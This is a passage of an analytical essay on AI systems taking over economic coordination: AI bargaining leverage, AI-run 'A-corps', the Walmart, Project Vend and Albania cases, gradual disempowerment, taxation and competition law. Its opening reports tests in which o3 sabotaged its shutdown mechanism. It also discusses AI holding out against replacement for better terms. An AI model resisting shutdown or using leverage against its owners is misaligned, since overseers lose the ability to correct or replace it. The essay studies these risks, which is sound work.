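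An AI system with goals of its own could have some leverage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their developers and users, because the goals emerge from training, instructions and stored memories that no person fully controls. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy.

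Those models date from 2025, and interfering with a shutdown script falls far short of holding out for better terms. But a system that could reliably prevent its own replacement would have some bargaining power, and copying might then strengthen its position. If all copies of a model shared one goal, a carmaker would gain nothing by replacing an uncooperative copy with a fresh one, much as an employer gains nothing by replacing one union member with another, and would need a different model. But a fresh copy would probably do as it was told if each copy cared only about its own task.

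A high replacement cost doesn't help an AI system unless the system also has goals of its own. Suppose ten years of a carmaker's supplier records exist only in one system's memory. An obedient system hands them over when asked, so the bargaining power belongs to whoever has the right to ask. The carmaker should settle who has that right in its contract with the developer.

### Companies that AI would run

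The law could also change the AI's position. An AI system can't currently own money or sign a contract in its own name, so even one with goals has to pursue them with someone else's property. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner of an A-corp would give an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to inspect network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. The A-corp's bank and trading partners would check these credentials before every transaction. Any action with valid credentials would legally be the company's own, so an A-corp couldn't get out of a bad purchase by blaming one of its agents.

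The proposal is mainly about liability. A public register would link each A-corp to identifiable people, who could lose what they had invested and, in some cases, more. Property would also give the AI manager something to lose. If the A-corp had to pay damages, it would have less money for the computing power the manager needs to pursue its goals. The manager would therefore have a reason to obey the law, even if it had no interest in the law as such, and to supervise the systems under it. Arbel and colleagues expect badly supervised A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that act consistently enough for courts and regulators to deal with them.

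Owners would keep a lot of power under this scheme. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who dislikes the AI's goals could take all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. They add that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it spend some of the company's assets on its own goals. The withholding argument gives a rough upper limit on this salary. If an A-corp earns $1 million a year under its current manager and would earn $900,000 under a replacement, the owner has no reason to pay more than $100,000 a year.

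One objection is that A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up gradual disempowerment, people's step-by-step loss of influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, there is a good chance that the returns from automation will go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. This might harm the economy less than taxing people does, since AI systems may not cut back their work to enjoy more leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they have earned trust, or require developers to train models in different ways so that they don't all end up with the same goals.

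The comparison is fair, and a public register would at least make the wealth visible. But Goldstein and Salib argue elsewhere that AI is not a natural monopoly. If they are right, the alternative to A-corps may be less bleak than this answer suggests, and they concede that it is uncertain where the gains will go. The point about tax is sound as far as money goes, but a heavily taxed A-corp could still decide who makes the country's car seats. A regulator who lets A-corps grow according to their records also has to be able to judge those records, which is the same problem the carmaker has with E.

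### What AI buyers and managers have done so far

Walmart has used a negotiating chatbot from the software company Pactum since 2021. Remko Van Hoek and co-authors, some of them Walmart managers, described the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. In a Canadian pilot with 89 suppliers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent in an average of 11 days. It saved Walmart 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and obtained longer payment terms. When Walmart extended it to other countries, it reached agreement with 68 percent of suppliers and saved 3 percent.

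People decided beforehand which suppliers the chatbot would approach and what it could offer them. It dealt with smaller suppliers, which Walmart's buyers had little time for, so it took few decisions away from anyone. Walmart got the discounts and Pactum got a customer, as we would expect from the withholding argument. Because the chatbot stayed within limits Walmart had set, we can learn little from the case about whether managers can supervise a system that chooses among important suppliers.

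Anthropic gave an AI system more freedom in Project Vend, which it described in 2025. For about a month, its model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices, wrote to wholesalers and dealt with customers by chat, while staff from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

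Claudius could set prices with few restrictions, so on paper it had plenty of real authority. In practice, much of that authority passed to the customers because it gave in to their requests too readily. An AI that withholds nothing from its owner may also withhold little from anyone else who can message it. A carmaker would have the same problem if a seat maker's salespeople could talk its purchasing system into a higher price.

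In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to enforce discipline. The chief executive reduced the number of discounts, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents ran on similar models, so the supervisor shared much of Claudius's leniency. A second layer of AI raises E only if it notices what the first layer missed.

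Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents recruit staff and order stock, while people serve the customers. In Stockholm the agent ordered far more of some supplies than a small café could use. Although an AI can manage workers, a company still has to employ them. The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, so they don't depend on the agent alone for their pay and legal protection.

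Albania has promised the most ambitious use of AI to award contracts. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that a system called Diella would award all public tenders, to protect them from bribery and threats. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September 2025, Diella told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

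As far as the public record shows, Diella hasn't decided any tenders. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a four-stage plan in which a human procurement expert reviews the system's recommendations. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. When the government launched a new public purchasing model in 2026, it said in a Media and Information Agency statement, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that humans would still make the decisions. Rama said that work on the new electronic system was about to begin.

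The plans would still give Diella a lot of influence. According to the Media and Information Agency, Diella would gather information on every business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect documents before bidding. It would also oversee technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. An official might still give final approval, but the system would have specified the work and judged the offers. Many of the purchases would go through one central body, so the government is concentrating its buying even if the AI doesn't work as promised.

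Whoever operates the system could have more power than the system or the official who signs. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The tenders in question don't include Diella's development, nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the investigation was continuing. But the allegations show why an evaluator that can't be bribed isn't enough. An operator could change its instructions or the records it reads, and every award would still look impartial.

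IntelliNews reports that the government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders. An audit would help most if losing bidders, or an auditor independent of AKSHI, could rerun an evaluation with the original documents and instructions and check whether the same firm won.

### How people hand decisions to AI assistants

Few companies have published figures on how often managers approve an AI's choice without examining it. There is much more data on what individuals ask of chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool called Clio that lets researchers study patterns without reading users' messages directly. They rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in one of three ways:

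- Reality distortion: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a theory that others are persecuting them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves a moral judgement to the AI, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over a decision or action that depends on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 cases in every 100 million conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues count as a risk factor, not as disempowerment. Problems were concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

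The ratings mostly measure potential because a chat log seldom shows what the user did next. In some conversations, though, users came back with regrets after sending messages the AI had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others repeatedly asked for scripts, in exchanges of more than 50 messages, and seemed to use each one almost unchanged.

These users had complete formal authority, since nobody made them send anything, so they are a reasonable small-scale example of how real authority can move to an AI that can't force a decision. But Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowerment unless it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that conflict with the person's own values. By that standard, a purchasing manager who approves every recommendation, and would have agreed with each after studying it, isn't disempowered. The rates therefore can't be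 used to estimate (1 − E)e, which includes every unchecked decision, whether it turns out well or badly.

Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users left feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models changed over that period, but the people who left feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may have liked being able to defer. But developers use such ratings in training, and Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. A company that trained its purchasing system on managers' approval could have the same problem. Managers who seldom investigate a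 contract can rate only how convincing the recommendation sounded, so their ratings would train the system to sound convincing.

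## From economic control to the loss of human influence

If a carmaker's managers stop checking its purchasing system, they lose some control over the company's orders. In gradual disempowerment, people in general would similarly lose control over the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden takeover and without any AI system seeking power, and that it could eventually lead to human extinction.

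### How people steer an economy

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy serves people because they have money to spend and because firms need them as workers. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living supplying it, and because the buyer has earned money too. People also steer the economy deliberately, by boycotting companies, going on strike or refusing to work in certain industries. Kulveit and colleagues think everyday spending and the need for labour matter more, although we rarely notice their effect because every economy so far has depended on them.

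AI could weaken people's influence as both consumers and workers. If it replaced most human labour, households could no longer rely mainly on wages and would have less to spend unless they found another income. Strikes would lose their force if AI could keep factories running, and an industry that people refused to work for could use AI instead.

AI could also take over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, which is where coordination roles come in.

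People can delegate a decision and still keep influence over it. If a user dislikes plastic packaging, a shopping agent with that preference on record might avoid it more consistently than the user would. The user loses influence if the agent starts choosing things the user wouldn't want and the user can't tell.

### What the American figures show

Kulveit and colleagues support their account with two figures for the United States. They report that consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and that labour's share has been around 60 percent for over a century.

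The consumption figure is about right for recent years. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts it at 67.9 percent in 2024. But the share was 74 percent in 1929, fell to 48 percent during the Second World War, and stayed close to 60 percent from the early 1950s until about 1980.

The labour share has been less stable than they suggest. The series they cite, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, starts at 63 percent in 1950, so it doesn't cover a century. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, uses a different measure, labour's share of business income outside farming. It fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further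 fall. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits made up less than half of national income. (These measures count income differently, so their levels aren't comparable.)

AI can't explain most of this decline. The share that Phillips reports has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, and companies couldn't hand much work to language models until long after that year. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says that the productivity gains so far predate AI.

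There is also some reason to doubt the link between wages and spending. Between 1960 and 2024, consumer spending rose from 61 to 68 percent of GDP even though the labour share fell. Households also live on pensions, dividends and government benefits, and this income evidently made up for the decline, but it might not if the labour share fell to 10 percent. Total spending also doesn't show who is spending, so a few rich households could account for more of it than before.

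Neither figure measures who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those measures would be more useful than the labour share for studying coordination roles.

### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose total spending is $100 and people direct $90 of it. If the economy grows tenfold and people direct $200 of the $1,000, they can buy more than twice as much, but their share has fallen from 90 to 20 percent. The other $800 might go to data centres, power stations and robots that mostly serve other AI systems. Since GDP and living standards would both be rising, few people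 might notice a problem.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a household that earns $100 a day might spend $40 on rent, food and heating. If its income doubles to $200 but competition for land and energy makes those necessities six times as expensive, they cost $240. Entertainment could still be almost free, because it would need little besides cheap computing.

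Relative disempowerment doesn't have to lead to absolute disempowerment. The household would be fine if its income rose to $300, even if that was a tiny fraction of what AI companies spent. The outcome depends on whether people's incomes keep up with the prices of things that are hard to produce more of, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate those incomes or prices.

### How economic and political power could reinforce each other

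Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would step in long before people went hungry, because economic power can buy political influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for looser rules, grow under those rules and then afford more lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

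AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. States have had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights because they needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff government offices. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in its offices and security forces would lose less by ignoring its voters. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write and explain the laws.

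If people lost their wages and the state redistributed income through a monthly payment to everyone, the payment would protect them from the market. But they would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of people's economic security onto a political system that is itself becoming less responsive.

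### Delegation without a dominant firm

None of this requires a dominant coordinator. Suppose ten equal carmakers each spend $10 million a year on people who check the contracts their AI systems propose. One carmaker stops checking, and the extra mistakes cost it only $2 million. It can use the $8 million it saves to cut prices and win customers, so the others follow. Once all ten have stopped, competition passes the savings on to car buyers and profits return to roughly where they started. The ten carmakers are still the same size, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is still 1,000, but nobody checks the contracts. If just one carmaker rehired its checkers, its costs would be $8 million higher than its rivals'.

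This is the same competitive pressure as in Critch's production web. Kulveit and colleagues add that it could start before AI is good enough to do the job. If a carmaker expects software to choose its suppliers in five years, it has little reason to train young purchasing staff now. Employment law adds to the pressure, since employing a person means paying payroll taxes and following workplace rules that have few equivalents for AI.

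The pressure to delegate exists only if delegating is profitable. If mistakes cost each carmaker $15 million, those that keep their checkers outcompete the rest. GM lost ground to Toyota partly because of its purchasing methods, so bad coordination can hurt a company competitively, but only when the company itself pays for the mistakes. If the AI systems gradually stop ordering from small workshops and a town loses its employer, that loss doesn't appear in any carmaker's accounts.

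### One or many coordinators, run by people or by AI

Whether a few coordinators dominate is a separate question from whether people control them, so there are four cases:

| | People control the coordinators | AI systems control the coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | A small group decides for everyone else | One system's goals shape most production |
| Many coordinators | Influence is spread widely, but competition rewards those that delegate | Nobody decides the overall direction, and people's influence shrinks |

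If an economy has a single coordinator and people control it, some people keep a great deal of influence and most have very little. Suppliers and workers have no other coordinator to deal with. Still, a government can identify the people in charge, tax them and hold them to account, as long as they don't also control the government.

An economy with many coordinators under human control is the closest of the four to today's. A seat maker that dislikes one carmaker's terms can try another, and customers can choose among several brands. But this arrangement may not last, because each carmaker gains by checking less.

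If a single AI system were in control, the outcome would depend on its goals. People might live well under a system that shared their goals, but they would have no alternative if it didn't. With many AI coordinators, no system could dictate terms, and goods might be very cheap. But no one could change the economy's overall direction either, because a coordinator that gave more weight to people's interests at its own expense would lose business to the others.

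Breaking up a dominant coordinator could therefore make economic power less concentrated but increase the risk of losing control to AI. Suppose one company places all of a country's seat orders. It earns $30 million a year more than it would under competition and spends $10 million of that on people who check its AI's decisions. A court then splits it into ten firms. Seat makers gain bargaining power, as the suppliers in the Shapley example did when a second coordinator competed for the same job. But competition removes the extra profit, and each firm can undercut the others by dismissing its checkers.

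If an AI system already controlled the original company, splitting it might change little, because ten firms that all use copies of the same model could keep making the same decisions. If the firms use different models with different goals, suppliers gain some choice, but competition between the models could leave even less room for what people want.

Monopoly doesn't safeguard human influence. A monopoly can afford human checks but has little reason to pay for them, because its customers can't leave. It also has no rivals to compare its AI's choices with. Breaking up a monopoly is most likely to reduce both the concentration of economic power and the loss of human influence if every successor company has to keep the same human checks, so that none can gain by dropping them.

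### Whether owning capital would protect people

People who own shares would still receive an income if nobody needed their work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning shares would keep them in control. Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them with the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the industrial revolution began, but were minor players within 100 to 200 years.

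Millidge gives five reasons:

1. New kinds of capital appear. Factories came to matter more than farmland, and aristocrats who held on to their land missed much of the growth.
2. Investors can't buy a share of everything. Much of the growth comes from new firms, which often need little outside money.
3. Owners can't charge for value they don't foresee. A landlord who understands farming may rent a site to a factory for far less than it is worth to the industrialist.
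4. Losses compound. Even if only 1 percent of the gains go to newcomers, the newcomers reinvest them, so the original owners' share keeps shrinking.
5. Owners have little control over managers, who know the business better. AI managers would widen that gap.

The fourth reason depends heavily on how much leaks. Let s be people's share of all capital, r the return on capital in one round, and ℓ the fraction of people's return that goes to AI owners. If everyone reinvests everything, people's share in the next round is

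$$s\left(1-\frac{r\ell}{1+r}\right).$$

Suppose people start out owning all the capital and total capital doubles each round, so r is 1. After ten doublings, people own 95 percent with a leak of 1 percent, 60 percent with a leak of 10 percent, and 6 percent with a leak of 50 percent. With the 1 percent leak, capital would have to double 138 times before people owned only half. Millidge is right that any leak matters eventually, but only a large one would matter soon. Millidge expects a large one, because established owners have probably captured less than half of the new value in past periods of growth.

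It also matters who receives the leaked wealth. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, and AI systems can't currently own property. If the gains go to the founders of AI companies, wealth moves from some people to others. Millidge's first four reasons lead to AI ownership only if the law changes or AI systems find a way to control assets without owning them. The fifth requires neither condition, because owners can lose real authority while keeping all their shares.

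Readers of the essay's LessWrong version disagreed about how European nobles fared. One pointed out that their heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that revolutions and land reform ruined many of the rest. The example of the rich heirs still supports part of Millidge's case, since they live comfortably without running the economy. Millidge expects much the same for people in general, who would live well above today's standards while their share of control falls.

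A better objection in the same discussion was that people could employ AI too. If developers can build AI systems that are fully loyal and as capable as any others, the owners of 90 percent of the capital would have 90 percent of the best managers and investors working for them. Those owners would know as much as anyone else, and their managers would not pursue goals of their own. Such systems would answer most of Millidge's reasons, but a carmaker that can't check its purchasing system can't easily tell whether that system is loyal. Another commenter questioned whether a peaceful loss of control would be bad if AI systems deserve moral consideration as people do. The reply was that those who gained control might not show people the same consideration.

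Capital also protects only the people who own some. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Philip Trammell's newsletter, argues that ordinary savers are increasingly shut out of the returns on AI. When it appeared, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI, but Americans couldn't do so through their workplace pension plans. If a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, ordinary savers can buy them, but people with no savings still can't.

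### Votes and the comparison with oil states

People without capital would still have votes, which could be enough to protect them. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to cut their pensions. Millidge also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks governments would probably share out some of the wealth.

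Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because of rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so they have less influence over it, and it can use the resource income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effects if it made up most of a government's income.

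Some writers use the same comparison to describe a fairly good outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a post from the blog No Set Gauge, whose best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In that scenario, everybody would live well, but people without capital would have almost no chance of changing the wider world.

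Research on oil states gives the pessimists partial support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and much of the profit stopped going abroad.

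If Andersen and Ross are right, the key factor is whether the government itself collects the money, as it would with a tax on AI. But the evidence is mostly about dictatorships lasting longer, with much less about established democracies collapsing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. On this evidence, a country with strong institutions could probably live on AI revenue for some time without losing its elections, but such revenue might make it even harder for citizens of a dictatorship to gain the right to elect their government.

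Oil states may also be a poor guide because they still need people to staff the ministries and the police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that protect pensioners depend on people in the same way. AI could remove this last dependence, and oil states provide no evidence of what would happen then.

### Taxing AI and sharing out the money

If wages shrink, so does the revenue a government can raise from them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of GDP:

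$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the tax can raise at most 46 percent of GDP when labour receives 60 percent of income, but only 18 percent when labour receives 20 percent. Governments would have to find other taxes even if they spent no more than they do now.

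Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often charge by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a developer that charged $1 for some tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies, which run the models, would help verify the count by comparing their records with the developer's reports. The money would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

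Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as easier to audit and less likely to discourage innovation than other taxes on automation. They expect less harm to innovation partly because the tax would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI services sold to businesses. A household would pay tax on its chatbot, but a carmaker would pay none on its AI purchasing system. The tax could raise money to support people who had lost their jobs, but it would not slow the transfer of coordination roles to AI. It could also miss much of the spending on AI, because companies might end up using far more of it than households do.

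*Capital in the 22nd Century* considers a world where AI has automated all work and the rich can pass on their wealth indefinitely. It concludes that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would have to be global. Such a tax would address ownership more directly than a token tax does, but governments would have to agree on it, and each could attract investors by staying out.

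Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, partly to pay for keeping people in important jobs. They regard the tax as a stopgap, because companies would have more reason to avoid it the more it cost them, and countries without it might grow faster. Irwin and colleagues argue for passing such taxes early, while governments still depend on their citizens. Acting early makes sense even if one doubts the rest of the argument, because repealing an unnecessary tax is much easier than recovering lost political influence.

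### Whether people would resist

Nearly everyone in these scenarios goes along with what is happening, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers their main flaw. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of influence but none that would counteract it. If thousands of people in a car-making region lost their jobs to AI, they might strike, form a political movement and elect a government that restricted AI purchasing. A convincing scenario would have to explain why such efforts fail.

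Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, fear that AI will soon take over could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval before AI could take over. Jedlička calls such a disruption a social singularity. It could slow AI development, but it could also make matters worse, for instance if rival governments reacted to the same fear by racing to build military AI.

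The criticism fairly describes what the scenario emphasises, but Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why resistance could fail. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because police and soldiers may sympathise. Both would become less effective as AI took over those jobs. A strike by car workers can win restrictions on AI while the factory still needs them, but might achieve nothing ten years later. Neither side shows whether people would act early enough, and they would have the least reason to if disempowerment were slow and comfortable.

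*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that governments would be too busy with visible crises to act, but supports this only with a simulation built on assumed relationships.

### How quickly institutions would let it happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, which would limit how fast its effects arrive. For example, AI might discover new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* about work where safety matters, in which adoption can lag decades behind invention.

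Purchasing has such bottlenecks too. An AI system could agree on the price of a door latch in minutes, but somebody still has to make the mould and crash-test the latch. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Choosing suppliers is more like the open-ended tasks, so carmakers may have good reason to keep people involved even after AI systems can handle the price negotiations.

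This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people lose control within a few years. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process. Competition would also wear down some bottlenecks more easily than others. For example, a carmaker could abolish its own rule that a manager must read every contract, but it would still have to run the crash tests required by law.

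Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's failures as well as trying to prevent them. A slow transition would give people time to make these changes. If carmakers took thirty years to hand over their purchasing to AI, voters would have six or seven elections to respond. But most of the buyers who remembered how to choose a supplier without AI would retire in that time.

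## What competition law and other rules could limit

To limit an AI coordinator, governments could use existing competition law, which lets authorities block mergers, prosecute cartels and punish dominant companies that shut out rivals. But most of this law concerns how a company gained its position or how it treats competitors, so a coordinator could acquire a great deal of economic power without breaking any of it.

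Suppose one company's AI system places 60 percent of a country's car-seat orders, and four rivals place 10 percent each. Carmakers chose the company because it found them better seats. It pays workshops as little as they will accept, passes the savings to carmakers, and has no agreement with its rivals.

### Mergers

American law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, in the December 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger has this effect if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. A merger of firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab points. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

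If the seat coordinator bought one of its rivals, the index would rise by 2 × 60 × 10 = 1,200 points, from 4,000 to 5,200, and the authorities would very probably object. If it instead won all of that rival's customers by finding them better seats, the index would rise by the same amount, but merger law wouldn't apply because the coordinator hadn't bought the rival.

Small purchases can also escape the presumption. A firm with 30 percent of a market that buys a rival with 1 percent adds only 60 points. Four such purchases in a row add 252 points, though none reaches 100. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the authorities now examine serial acquisitions more closely, and they can investigate a deal after it has closed. But companies don't have to give advance notice of deals worth $133.9 million or less, so the authorities may not hear of them in time.

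The thresholds still apply as policy. The 2010 guidelines raised them to an index of 2,500 and an increase of 200, and the 2023 version returned them to their 1982 levels. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the Trump administration kept the 2023 version for continuity, and Chambers found in July 2026 that it still shaped reviews. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that the Supreme Court has not ruled on the merits of a merger case since 1975, so nobody knows how much weight the Court would now give to concentration alone. Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025) reports that at least one lower court has accepted the new thresholds.

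### Monopolisation and abuse of dominance

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation in the United States. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through something other than a better product, business skill or historical accident. The seat coordinator grew by having a better product, so it would win a monopolisation case under this test.

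Its low payments to workshops would probably not change the result. American courts don't treat a high monopoly price as illegal in itself, and they have been similarly tolerant of powerful buyers that pay low prices. In *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984), a federal appeals court allowed a large health insurer in Massachusetts to stop doctors from charging its patients extra. The court reasoned that the insurer was in effect a buyer bargaining for a low price.

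Antitrust law can be hard to enforce even against a company that has bought its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the commission had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly, and the commission appealed in January 2026.

European Union law also permits a company to become dominant by being better, but prohibits it from then abusing its position. The EU treaty lists unfair purchase prices among the possible abuses, so the workshops would have a case in principle. They would need a fair price for comparison, which is hard to find when one buyer places most of the orders. Film producers had a similar problem when they complained that French television companies paid them too little for broadcasting rights. The European Commission rejected the complaint, and the Court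 of Justice upheld its decision in 1985.

German law on relative market power, which the cartel office used against Edeka, might help a dependent workshop sooner. But the office would have to show that the coordinator's demands had no objective justification, and a lower bid from another workshop usually justifies a lower price.

The seat coordinator would face much greater legal risk if it changed its behaviour slightly:

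| What the coordinator might do | Law that could apply |
|---|---|
| Buy a rival | Merger law |
| Agree with a rival on what to pay workshops | Cartel law |
| Forbid carmakers to use other coordinators | Monopolisation or abuse of dominance |
| Buy a seat factory and rank its bids above better ones | Mainly EU law on abuse of dominance |
| Demand bonuses from dependent workshops and offer nothing in return | German law on relative market power |

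If it did none of these things, it could decide how most of the country's workshops operate, and competition law would provide almost no grounds for action. This gap has a good reason, because a company that risked punishment for winning customers would have less reason to improve. Competition law applies even less to ten equal carmakers that all stop checking their AI systems, since none of them is dominant.

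### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require proof of harm. It imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", even those that grew by being better. Gatekeepers are large companies that provide listed services, such as search engines, operating systems, marketplaces and virtual assistants. A service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for its provider to qualify.

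The seat coordinator would still fall outside the act, because it has a few dozen carmakers as customers and no consumers. The act was a response to companies like Google and Amazon, so its thresholds fit a shopping agent much better than a purchasing system.

The act also covers shopping agents only in part. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, explains in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* that the act applies to AI built into a gatekeeper's listed service, but that a standalone assistant doesn't clearly fit any listed category. Regulators could apply the act to one only by treating it as, for example, a search engine or virtual assistant. The Commission has asked for views on whether to revise the list.

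In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) distinguish two dangers. The owner of an operating system could shut out other companies' agents, or a powerful agent could itself become a gatekeeper and steer its users' spending. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is better suited to the first danger. They say a gatekeeper must let users uninstall its agent unless the agent is essential, and must give outside agents the same access to a phone's hardware and software as its own agent has. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify what this means for Google's Android. The act lists cloud computing among the services it covers, but not the AI models that agents run on.

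On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. The designation covers only that function, not the rest of the conversation, as Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The DMA is a separate law, so the designation doesn't trigger its ban on self-preferencing or its rules on access for competitors. That would require a separate Commission decision, though the Commission may now find it easier to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine under the DMA too.

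### Letting users and suppliers take their data elsewhere

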